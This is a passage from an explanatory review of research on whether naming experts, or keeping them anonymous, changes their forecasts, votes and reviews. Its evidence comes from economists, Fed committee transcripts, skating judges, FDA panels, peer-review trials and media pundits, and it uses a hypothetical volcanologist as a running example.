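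Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, also find that individuals revise too much while their average revises too little. They find the same pattern among people who don't call themselves professional forecasters, who presumably have less to gain from publicity. But in a test resembling Gemmi and Valchev's, Broer and Kohlhas got mixed results on shared news. Gemmi and Valchev attribute the disagreement to their own focus on the unexpected part of the news. Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that forecasters exaggerate than they do about why.

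### Worse forecasters, better averages

Exaggeration makes individual forecasts less accurate but can make their average more accurate. An average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to information the forecasters share. Forecasters who lean too heavily on their own evidence partly correct this, and the noise in their separate evidence largely cancels out in the average.

Suppose ten forecasters start from the same consensus, and each has independent evidence as precise as that consensus. The table gives the average squared error, scaled so that repeating the consensus scores 1. The weights come from the earlier volcano example and are 0.25 for a forecaster who fears standing out, 0.5 for an honest one and 0.618 for one in a contest.

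| Weight on own evidence | Error of each forecaster | Error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.618 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The contest makes each forecaster's predictions about 6 percent worse but cuts the error of their average by a third. Herding makes both individual forecasts and the average worse, but it harms the average far more. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that incentives to stand out make the real survey's consensus 30 to 100 percent more precise than the average of the forecasters' true beliefs. This may partly explain why the Blue Chip consensus beat nearly every firm that contributed to it.

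Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs post forecasts of company earnings. They tracked which pages users opened before forecasting. The more of other people's information users viewed, the less weight they put on their own. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less accurate.

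Users who look at more pages may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang arranged an experiment with Estimize. For randomly selected stocks and users, the site hid other people's forecasts. The average of these independent forecasts was more accurate, and Estimize later required users to forecast before they could see the others.

The experiment varied only what forecasters could see of others. It is therefore evidence about learning from the crowd, which can be honest, and gives no direct evidence on whether attaching a name changes a forecast. The result is still useful to organisers, because a panel whose members see one another's numbers too early can lose information even if nobody is protecting a reputation.

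### Comparing named and anonymous panels

Forecasters choose which surveys to join. A consultant who depends on publicity has good reason to join the Blue Chip survey, which names its forecasters, and little reason to answer an anonymous one. If forecasts in the named survey are bolder, that may be because being named makes people bolder or because named surveys attract bolder people. The surveys also differ in timing, and Croushore warns that forecasters who answer two weeks later have more data.

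Some forecasters take part in both named and anonymous surveys. Gemmi and Valchev present evidence that, for convenience, they give the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already given the named ones. A forecaster who shaded her number for her clients then repeats the shaded number in the anonymous survey, so a match between the two doesn't show what she would have said if she had never published a forecast.

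Economists disagree about whether forecasters are honest when they give surveys the same forecasts they sell to clients. Keane and Runkle, quoted by Ottaviani and Sørensen, argued that these forecasts must be honest because clients pay for accuracy. Gemmi and Valchev think the clients are the source of the distortion. The large errors of independent forecasters count against Keane and Runkle's argument, because they make it hard to believe that the market rewards accuracy alone.

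Published names let researchers look up what else might be influencing a forecaster. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes a paper by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, who linked members of the *Wall Street Journal* panel to their political affiliations. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democrats did, and their forecasts were less accurate. That gap is nearly as wide as the average distance between a bank's forecast and the Blue Chip consensus. If the newspaper had withheld the names, the same bias could have been in the data, but no one could have traced it.

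A clean test would randomly assign forecasters who had not yet published a number to a named or an anonymous survey, then score both groups. None of the surveys here did this. They show that professionals often depart further from the consensus than their evidence justifies, especially when they sell forecasts under their own names, but not how much a promise of anonymity would reduce this. Nearly all of the tests also concern quantities such as growth and earnings, where a forecast can be close without being exactly right, whereas a single event either happens or doesn't.

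## What happened when expert panels lost or gained anonymity?

Outside economic forecasting, several institutions have changed who could see their experts' judgments while the work stayed much the same. A few researchers have also deliberately varied who could see them. The experts in these cases gave numerical marks, voted, wrote criticism or argued in a meeting, but none stated probabilities.

| Experts | What they produced | What changed |
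|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, from 1993 | Speech and votes | Members learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings |
| Figure-skating judges, from 2002 | Numerical marks | The sport hid which judge gave which mark |
| US drug advisory committees, from 2007 | Yes-or-no votes | Members voted at the same moment instead of in turn |
| Medical journals' reviewers, around 2000 | Written criticism and a recommendation | Editors told authors, and sometimes readers, who had written a review |
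| Committees in a laboratory | Speech and votes | Researchers varied how much outsiders could see |

### A committee finds out that it is on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the twelve presidents of its regional banks. For years the Fed had taped the committee's meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members thought no word-for-word record survived. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that it had kept transcripts and agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

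Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had told a congressional committee that members tried out new ideas in meetings, rejected many of them and often changed their minds. He thought publication would put this at risk. People who expect every half-formed thought to be published might try out fewer ideas.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled this worry for members who care what outsiders will conclude about their ability. They tested the model on the committee's deliberations and found that members became less inclined to dissent from the chairman once they knew the transcripts would be published.

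Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) expected publicity to have both a benefit, making members prepare better (the discipline effect), and a cost, making them agree more (the conformity effect). To measure both, they used algorithms that sort the words in the transcripts into topics. The way members spoke changed a great deal after 1993, but the economy and the committee's membership were changing too. They therefore compared the change among less experienced members with the change among veterans, reasoning that newcomers have more reputation to build and should react more strongly.

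They found evidence of both effects. Their measure of each member's influence on the discussion suggested that the gain from discipline outweighed the loss from conformity.

Comparing newcomers with veterans removes the effect of changes that affected all members equally, but not of other changes that affected newcomers differently. For example, in February 1994 the Fed also began announcing its rate decisions right after its meetings, which brought members more attention. Influence is an indirect measure of how good a decision is, since a well-prepared newcomer can persuade colleagues of something false.

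Members who knew that meetings were on the record may also have settled more of their disagreements in private beforehand. The transcripts would then contain less dissent even if members disagreed as much as ever.

Members reacted even though outsiders wouldn't read their words for five years. Gemmi and Valchev inferred from the same delay that Fed staff had nobody to impress with their Greenbook forecasts. They may still be right, because a large staff produces the Greenbook together, whereas a transcript identifies each speaker. But promising experts a delay before publication may not have the same effect as promising them anonymity.

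### Figure skating hides its judges

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union, among other changes to its judging system, stopped disclosing which judge had given which mark. It hoped to disrupt deals between judges, because a judge who has traded a vote needs to check that the other side kept its promise. But anonymity also made it much harder for journalists and fans to catch a biased judge.

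Eric Zitzewitz (2014) studied the effects of the change in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* Under the old rules, anyone could compare a judge's mark for a skater from her own country with the rest of the panel's marks. The new rules hid which judge gave which mark, but not who sat on each panel, so researchers could still check whether skaters did better when one of the judges was a compatriot. This advantage includes the judge's own bias and any votes she has traded for.

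Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that the secrecy made judges favour skaters from their own countries even more. The data covered 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, before the reform, and later events, including 23 from 2002 to 2004.

The main difficulty is that the Union also changed how it turned marks into results. Before the reform, a majority of the judges decided each skater's placement. A new formula can change how much one biased mark matters, so the formula, rather than the secrecy, might explain part of the increase in favouritism. The evidence that secrecy failed to reduce favouritism is stronger than the evidence that it caused the increase.

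Who chooses the judges helps explain why secrecy failed. In ski jumping, where a central body appears to select the judges, biased judges were less likely to get an Olympic place. In figure skating, where national federations seem to choose them, biased judges were more likely to get one. Hiding the marks protected a biased skating judge from public embarrassment, but her federation could still see how its skaters did and ask her how she had voted. Similarly, if the regional tourist board funds Marta's observatory, removing her name from a published forecast would protect her from angry readers but leave her just as dependent on the board. Readers would also no longer be able to find out that the board was paying her.

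Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's marks again, and in 2016 the International Skating Union voted to do so. The sport had replaced its 2002 scoring system more than a decade earlier, so we can learn little about the effect of secrecy in 2002 by comparing the years before and after 2016.

### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Members used to vote aloud, one after another, so the last voter had heard everyone else. In 2007 the agency told its committees to vote simultaneously.

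Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, stress that votes were still open after this reform, so the public and the other panellists could link each vote to a person. They connect the preference for open voting with suspicions of collusion between experts and the drug industry. The reform changed only what panellists knew about one another's votes when they cast their own.

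When committees switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously, the share of questions on which they were unanimous fell from about 45 percent to 26 percent, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. But unanimity is sensitive to small changes in how often individual members dissent. In a hypothetical committee of twelve people who dissent independently, the same drop would occur if each member's chance of breaking with the majority rose from about 6 percent to about 11 percent.

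Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the reform and data on more than 10,000 votes to estimate how many panellists had been following the others. They estimate that about half of panellists were willing to vote against their own private assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. The second figure is much lower because panellists willing to follow the others often agreed with them anyway.

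Some of these votes may reflect learning from colleagues rather than concern for reputation. Simultaneous voting prevents both, so comparing votes before and after the reform can't separate the two. The estimates also depend on the assumptions in Newham and Midjord's model of how panellists decide, and on the drugs and panellists being similar before and after 2007. That similarity is open to doubt because the reform came amid controversy over conflicts of interest on the committees.

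Even when panel members vote simultaneously, they discuss a drug first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analyses meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 at which at least one member voted against the majority. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. Early speakers may persuade others and so help create the majority, which would explain this pattern even though late speakers have the most opportunity to fall into line. If so, simultaneous voting removes the influence of earlier votes but not of earlier speeches.

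### Signing a peer review

Scientific journals ask outside experts to criticise submitted papers and recommend whether to publish them. Most journals traditionally hid reviewers' names from authors. Some editors have randomly assigned reviewers to be named or anonymous. Random assignment removes most of the doubts about the evidence from the Fed and figure skating.

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment at the British Medical Journal in which the researchers sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers. They asked one reviewer to be named to the paper's authors and promised the other anonymity. Two editors who didn't know which reviewer had been promised anonymity scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven features, such as how well it assessed the methods and whether it supported its criticisms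 with examples.

Walsh and colleagues later ran a similar trial at a psychiatry journal. They asked 322 reviewers whether they would be willing to sign their reviews. Each time a willing reviewer received a paper, the researchers decided at random whether the author would learn the reviewer's name. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 review of research on open publishing, lists the trial among the studies that found signed reviews to be better.

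In the third trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might...*, Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) returned to the British Medical Journal to test the effect of a larger audience. Reviewers there now routinely signed their reviews to authors. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the journal might also publish their signed reviews online.

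In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the reviewers with more exposure.

| Trial | Quality (1 to 5) | Recommended rejection | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: named to authors, or anonymous | 3.09 and 3.06 | 44% and 49% | No significant difference |
| Psychiatry journal: named to authors, or anonymous | 3.35 and 3.14 | 18% and 33% | 123 and 99 minutes |
| 2010: possibly online, or seen by authors only | 0.04 apart | 38% and 43% | 182 and 157 minutes |

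Both journals had decided in advance that a difference in quality smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor, and none of the three trials found a difference close to that. In the two trials where greater exposure affected reviewing time, reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer. Signing therefore seems to make people work a little longer without making their reviews much better. The scores measure how thorough and constructive a review is, not whether its criticisms are correct. In an earlier study that van Rooyen and colleagues cite, 221 reviewers commented on the same paper, and those who had to sign were no better at spotting its errors.

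The effect may also be small because these trials hid reviewers' identities from authors but not from the journal. A reviewer still has a reputation with the editor, who decides whether to use her again and may matter more than authors do to how hard she works.

Severity is more relevant to stated probabilities, because recommending rejection of a colleague's paper is an unwelcome judgment. In all three trials the more exposed reviewers recommended rejection less often, but only the gap in the psychiatry trial is too large to attribute to chance. The 1999 result is uncertain enough that its true gap could be just as large, so the two trials don't contradict each other. The psychiatry trial's signed reviews were also more courteous, although nearly all the reviews were polite.

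The 2010 trial was a weak test of whether a public audience makes reviewers more lenient, because the journal published reviews only for papers it accepted. If a reviewer recommended rejection and the editors agreed, the review would not appear online.

### People who decline to take part

Attaching names can also change who takes part. In the 1999 trial, 35 percent of the reviewers asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23 percent of those promised anonymity. Nine of the 44 who declined in the first group said they did so mainly because they opposed signed reviews.

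Because the editors then found replacements, the named group ended up with more people who didn't mind signing than the anonymous group. The psychiatry trial avoided this problem by randomising only people who had already agreed to sign, and the two groups returned almost identical shares of their reviews (87 and 88 percent). Its results therefore describe only willing signers, who were about three-quarters of those the journal asked. The editors also scored 57 reviews by people who had refused to sign, and these averaged 2.78, lower than either group in the trial.

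In van Rooyen and colleagues' 2010 study, 55 percent of the reviewers approached declined. Refusals can't be compared between the two groups because reviewers declined before learning which group their paper was in. None of those who had agreed dropped out on learning that their review might go online. The refusals may reflect the study's topic or how busy doctors are. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews for five journals that began publishing review reports and found no significant fall in willingness to review. However, those journals weren't randomly assigned, and a journal can publish a report without the reviewer's name.

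The same thing could happen in a survey of experts. Suppose Marta and two colleagues think the volcano is dangerous but skip any survey that prints names because they would rather not be quoted. The average estimate of the danger will then be lower in a named survey than in an anonymous one, even if every participant in both states exactly what they believe.

### What outsiders see in a laboratory committee

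Researchers can study the effects of publicity more precisely by setting up their own committees. In Fehrler and Hughes' *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), members receive private information about the right decision, discuss it and then vote. Some members' information is more accurate than others', and members want outsiders to think well of their ability. Fehrler and Hughes compared three levels of transparency and found, largely as their model had predicted, that greater transparency made committees worse at combining members' information, both in the discussion and in the vote.

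A hypothetical committee of three shows how this can happen. One member's information is right 90 percent of the time, and each of the other two has information that is right 60 percent of the time. If everyone admits how good their information is, the committee should follow the first member and will be right 90 percent of the time. But in front of an audience, the two less informed members have a reason to sound as sure as the first. If the committee then counts votes equally, it will be right only 79 percent of the time.

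This seems to conflict with Hansen and colleagues' conclusion that publicity did the Fed's committee more good than harm. But the researchers gave the laboratory committees their information, so members couldn't respond to publicity by preparing better. The experiment could detect the harm from publicity but not this benefit. Fehrler and Hughes also decided what made a participant look able, whereas the Fed's members had to guess what economists, politicians and future employers would think of them.

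### Effort, dissent and favours

How much publicity helps therefore depends partly on how much experts can still learn through extra effort. Before a Fed meeting, a member can always read another report. Marta, who has studied her volcano for twenty years, may have little left to read, and if so, an audience would mainly affect her willingness to contradict people.

The effect of anonymity also depends on how the experts would behave without public scrutiny. Figure-skating judges had federations to please, and publicity was one of the few things restraining them. For reviewers who signed their reviews, publicity was the problem, because it tempted them to go easy on an author who might one day review their own work. Researchers who want candid probabilities would need to know which group their experts resemble more, and one panel could contain both kinds.

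The FDA's reform doesn't fit the trade-off between openness and candour. Its panellists became less unanimous even though their names weren't hidden, because they could no longer see how the others had voted. Organisers may be able to get some of the independence they hope anonymity will provide by controlling when people see one another's answers.

It isn't clear how well findings about votes carry over to probabilities. A drug panellist has to vote yes or no, so mild pressure will usually leave her vote unchanged. Marta can give way by small amounts, from 30 percent to 27 or 25, so pressure too weak to change a vote could still change her estimate. But she may also feel less pressure, because she can disagree with her colleagues by only a few points, whereas a panellist who votes no against eleven colleagues is conspicuous.

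## Do audiences reward confident and extreme predictions?

Pundits, columnists and consultants depend on editors, viewers and clients choosing to hear from them again, whereas a drug panellist or peer reviewer keeps her role for the length of the job, whatever the public thinks of her. If editors, viewers and clients prefer confident forecasters, an expert who wants an audience has a reason to state a probability closer to 0 or 100 percent than the one she believes, even if her colleagues never see it.

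### The experts in demand

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, who also ran many of the accountability experiments described earlier. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for almost twenty years. As Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them by likelihood, so seven points meant 70 percent.

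Tetlock then compared these ratings with what happened. An expert was overconfident if, for example, the outcomes she gave nine points happened much less often than nine times in ten. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000 predictions, while WNYC's *The guessing game* gives more than 82,000. Counting the three ratings for each question separately would roughly account for the difference.

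Tetlock found that well-known experts forecast worse than obscure ones, although one might expect editors and producers to drop people who kept getting things wrong. According to Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, experts in demand were more overconfident than their less visible colleagues. Tetlock is more cautious in *The problem with punditry*, where he writes that the results "suggest" that people who expect fame to go with lower accuracy are closer to the truth. Even with such a tendency across a few hundred people, many famous experts could still forecast well.

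Tetlock argues that the media want simple, confident accounts. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that an expert who wants media attention shouldn't be diffident. In *How accurate are your pet pundits*, he writes that experts competing for attention are tempted to claim they know more than they do. "Boom and doom" pundits overclaimed most reliably. In their ten-year forecasts, for example, the boomsters exaggerated the chances of big positive changes.

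But overconfident people may seek more attention or accept more television invitations. Success may also make people overconfident, since regular calls from journalists could easily convince them that they know a lot. Tetlock's comparison can't separate these explanations. As with the economic forecasters, hiding names would remove deliberate exaggeration but not overconfidence.

The experts were also overconfident in the ratings they gave Tetlock for a research project rather than on air, which suggests that at least some of their overconfidence was sincere or had become a habit.

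### Why listeners trust a confident adviser

Psychologists call the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it by asking college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who had each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone explains that people believe a more confident adviser has made more correct judgments, even when that isn't true.

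Suppose two advisers both expect the same ten stocks to rise. One gives each stock a 70 percent chance, the other gives each 90 percent, and seven of them rise. The moderate adviser has the better average Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25 on a 0–1 scale where lower is better. But a listener who only counts correct calls sees seven out of ten for both, and may choose between them by how confident they sound.

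People who know more about a question often have good reason to give probabilities nearer 0 or 100, so an honest adviser's confidence is some evidence of knowledge. It is less reliable evidence when advisers know that audiences reward confidence, because they then have a reason to exaggerate it.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied this from the advisers' side. In one experiment, advisers competed to sell their advice. In another, each adviser was paired with a customer. Advisers were overconfident in both settings, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. This is better evidence for Tetlock's explanation than his own data because it shows that a market can change how confident people claim to be, though it doesn't show that the sellers were lying. Most research on confident advice has looked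 at the people who receive it, as Van Zant (2021) points out, so researchers know less about whether advisers deliberately claim more confidence than they feel.

Competition can also put pressure on people who would rather be honest. Moore (2023) describes a politician who wants to admit a policy's drawbacks but faces an unscrupulous rival who admits none. Marta would be in a similar position if a newspaper had room for only one volcanologist and the other candidate was certain.

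### When listeners can see the mistakes

Confidence is riskier when listeners find out who was right. In a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors trusted a confident witness more than a hesitant one until they learned that both had got a detail wrong. They then put more trust in the witness who had been less sure of that detail.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found the same with advisers. When participants learned how accurate the advisers had been, accurate advisers gained from showing confidence, while confident but inaccurate ones got low credibility ratings. But when that information was missing or cost something to obtain, participants trusted the confident adviser. They were also less likely to check confident advice, so confidence may help an inaccurate adviser avoid being found out.

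A common example, the 2016 US presidential election, suggests that listeners need more than a list of hits and misses to judge forecasters. Tetlock says in the Wharton interview that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70 percent chance of winning, and the most overconfident gave her 95 or 98 percent. Because she lost, the one-sided Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.49 for a forecast of 70 percent and 0.96 for 98 percent. Someone who remembers only that both experts expected Clinton to win would blame them equally. If she had won, the 98 percent forecast would have scored better than the 70 percent one.

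For catastrophe probabilities, which nobody can score in time, the experiments without feedback are the better guide to how listeners will judge the experts.

### Sounding sure and claiming certainty

People don't necessarily dislike hearing about uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and rated the advice; in the others, they chose between two advisers. As in earlier research, advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones. But participants didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one result was "more likely" than another.

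Most participants who had to choose between advisers preferred the one who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added the word "probably". In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that putting a confidence interval around an estimate may make people more willing to use it in place of their own forecast.

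These results are compatible with Price and Stone's if listeners judge an adviser's manner separately from the probability. Marta sounds ignorant if she says "I've no idea, maybe 30 percent?" but sounds like an expert if she expresses the same belief by saying "I have watched this volcano for twenty years, and I put it at 30 percent". An expert who can sound confident without changing the probability has less need to exaggerate. Wording also matters in smaller ways, as the 2024 paper *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* reports in its title.

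Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* tested whether participants stop to question an intuitive answer. Those who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed predictable. When advisers made several predictions, participants also gave them credit for varying their confidence, so an adviser with lower average confidence could seem more expert if it varied more from case to case. That makes sense, because someone who says 90 percent for one volcano and 5 percent for another appears to be telling them apart. An expert known to the public for a single number can't show this.

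### Followers on Twitter

In experiments, participants are given two advisers to judge. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, instead studied people who choose whom to follow. They collected more than a billion tweets from the 2012 baseball playoffs and the 2013 Super Bowl, and wrote software to pick out predictions. According to GeekWire, the software treated a tweet saying that one team would "destroy" another as more confident than one saying it would "beat" them.

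Professional pundits were right 47 percent of the time and amateurs 45 percent, so neither group did better than a coin toss. The Mary Sue's *Being Popular on Twitter’s More About Yelling Than About Being Right* reports that the professionals nevertheless scored much higher for confidence, at 0.480 against 0.313. ClickOnDetroit's *Need to win an argument shout louder* gives Smith and Wooten's estimates of how much accuracy and confidence would add to a pundit's following.

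| | Every prediction correct | Fully confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.4% more followers | Nearly 17% more |
| Amateurs | 7.3% more followers | 20% more |

No pundit calls every game correctly, so the accuracy figures are extrapolations. The comparison is also observational, and people who write that a team will be destroyed may be more entertaining in other ways. Fans can follow a loud pundit without believing his predictions, which weakens the study as evidence about trust. This matters less for the study as evidence about incentives, because a pundit whose income depends on his audience gains from a new follower either way.

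### Remembered for the hits

Audiences also reward forecasters for predicting something that almost nobody else expected. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. When extreme outcomes are very rare, people who weigh all the available information seldom predict one, while people who rely on intuition do so more often and are therefore more likely to predict one correctly.

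Suppose 100 volcanologists predict each year whether a volcano will erupt, which it does in 5 percent of years. Eighty of them are careful, and warn of an eruption in 20 percent of the years when one is coming and in 0.5 percent of quiet years. The other 20 are alarmists, who warn in 80 percent of years whatever the evidence. When the volcano erupts, journalists looking for people who predicted it will find, on average, 16 careful volcanologists and 16 alarmists, so alarmists make up half of this group but only a fifth of the profession.

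The careful volcanologists are wrong in about 4.5 percent of years and the alarmists in 77 percent. In later years, the 32 heroes will therefore be wrong about 41 percent of the time on average, and the 68 people nobody interviewed about 9 percent. The argument depends on alarmists being common enough, and warning often enough, to make up a large share of the heroes. If there were only two alarmists, nearly all the heroes would be careful forecasters, and a correct warning would be a sign of skill.

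Denrell and Fang tested the argument on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Their data covered about 50 economists between July 2002 and July 2005, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a 2013 interview, Denrell says that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5 percent, while the others' missed by an average of 17.4 percent.

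That figure describes one person, and anyone who makes enough extreme forecasts will get some right. Denrell also reports that the economists whose forecasts stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, and that laboratory studies gave similar results. One economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

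Denrell chose these forecasts partly because he thought the economists had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But Mitchell and Pearce found that independent forecasters on this panel strayed furthest from the consensus, so the boldest economists may have been seeking attention as well as judging badly. Tetlock also found that a striking success in one place was a poor guide to how well an expert would predict events in another. A magazine column that Cochrane (2014) quotes gives the example of experts who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia but also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania.

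### Judging only the disasters

Journalists who compare forecasts carefully, but only after disasters, can still penalise honest forecasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated outcomes that were partly predictable and partly random. An ideal forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" knew the same but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Across all outcomes, the ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Across only the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the ideal forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16.

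Extreme outcomes are usually partly due to chance, which an honest forecaster can't predict. When one happens, the honest forecast therefore looks too low, and a forecaster who always exaggerates looks wise. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes how a doomsayer could exploit this. Nobody notices a prediction of a financial crisis while the economy is doing well, so the doomsayer loses nothing by making one. If the crisis comes, the doomsayer gets television interviews and book sales.

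Tichy's remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened, which amounts to checking calibration. To do this for Marta, someone would have to record her forecasts in the quiet years, when no newspaper has a reason to.

### Does a clear number attract more blame?

Audiences may blame experts who advise governments for failing to warn of a disaster. After an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with failing to warn the public. As Lerch and colleagues recount, a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced them to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

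An expert in this position may want to avoid giving a number, as intelligence analysts often do. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that analysts get blamed for both false alarms and missed events, even though some events can't be predicted. Friedman, a political scientist, cites a study of declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994, in which 96 percent of the key judgments expressed probability in words with no clear numerical meaning.

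Such words can hide large disagreements. In 1951, US analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that vague words often expose the people who use them to blame rather than protecting them from it. His example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the report later said that they had meant about three in ten. Kennedy took the phrase as an endorsement, and complained afterwards that the Chiefs "had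 just sat there nodding, saying it would work". He couldn't easily have said that if they had written 30 percent. Friedman concludes from experiments and a review of supposed intelligence failures that vague estimates make it easier for critics to portray a judgment as worse than it was.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared how credible people found forecasters who stated probabilities in numbers or in words. When a forecaster had called an event improbable and it happened, people found her more credible if she had used a number, but when it didn't happen, they found her more credible if she had used words. For events she had called probable, the choice made no difference.

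If Marta believes the chance of an eruption is 10 percent, stating that number will therefore help her in the one case in ten when the volcano erupts, while a word such as "unlikely" will help her slightly in the other nine. The number is probably the safer choice, because an eruption could end her career and a quiet year would hardly affect it. But she would have to know this research to see that. Analysts who believe, rightly or wrongly, that vague words protect them will keep using them.

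### Towards the extremes or towards vagueness

Publicity pushes experts towards extreme probabilities most strongly when they compete for an audience that is free to leave, can't easily check the results, and remembers successes better than failures. Television pundits face these conditions, as do consultants to some extent. Publicity pushes experts towards caution when they already have the audience's attention, as official advisers do, and have more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a striking success. Marta might therefore tell a television interviewer that an eruption is "coming", and write in her report to the ministry that one "cannot be excluded".

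Marta's television forecast is both bold and vague. It gives viewers the confident account they like, and because she gives no date, nobody can show that she was wrong. An organiser who asks her for the probability that the event will happen within twelve months prevents her from being this vague, which is a benefit of numerical questions even when the answers are public.

However, asking for numbers can also distort estimates. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But professionals who stated their own estimates as numbers were more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

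Overconfidence also occurs without a television audience. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although they had incentives to be accurate.

When an event is rare, listeners who like confidence reward probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, while listeners who celebrate lone successes reward probabilities far from the consensus. If the consensus on Marta's volcano is 10 percent, a colleague who says there is no chance of an eruption sounds confident, and one who says it will certainly erupt sounds confident and also stands out. Marta, at 30 percent, doesn't sound very confident or stand out much. Such audiences may reduce the number of forecasts in the middle of the range,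 as career incentives do in the economists' models, but here because people with moderate views leave the debate or round their numbers up or down.

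## Does a forecast stated in public become harder to revise?

Suppose Marta writes in a newspaper article that the volcano has a 15 percent chance of erupting, and a month later the gas readings climb. She can publish a higher number, but readers can compare it with the old one and wonder how much she knew the first time. She may also be reluctant to change a number she has put in writing, even if nobody read it. Psychologists and economists have studied both kinds of pressure, mostly with tasks much simpler than forecasting.

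### Written, erased and signed judgments

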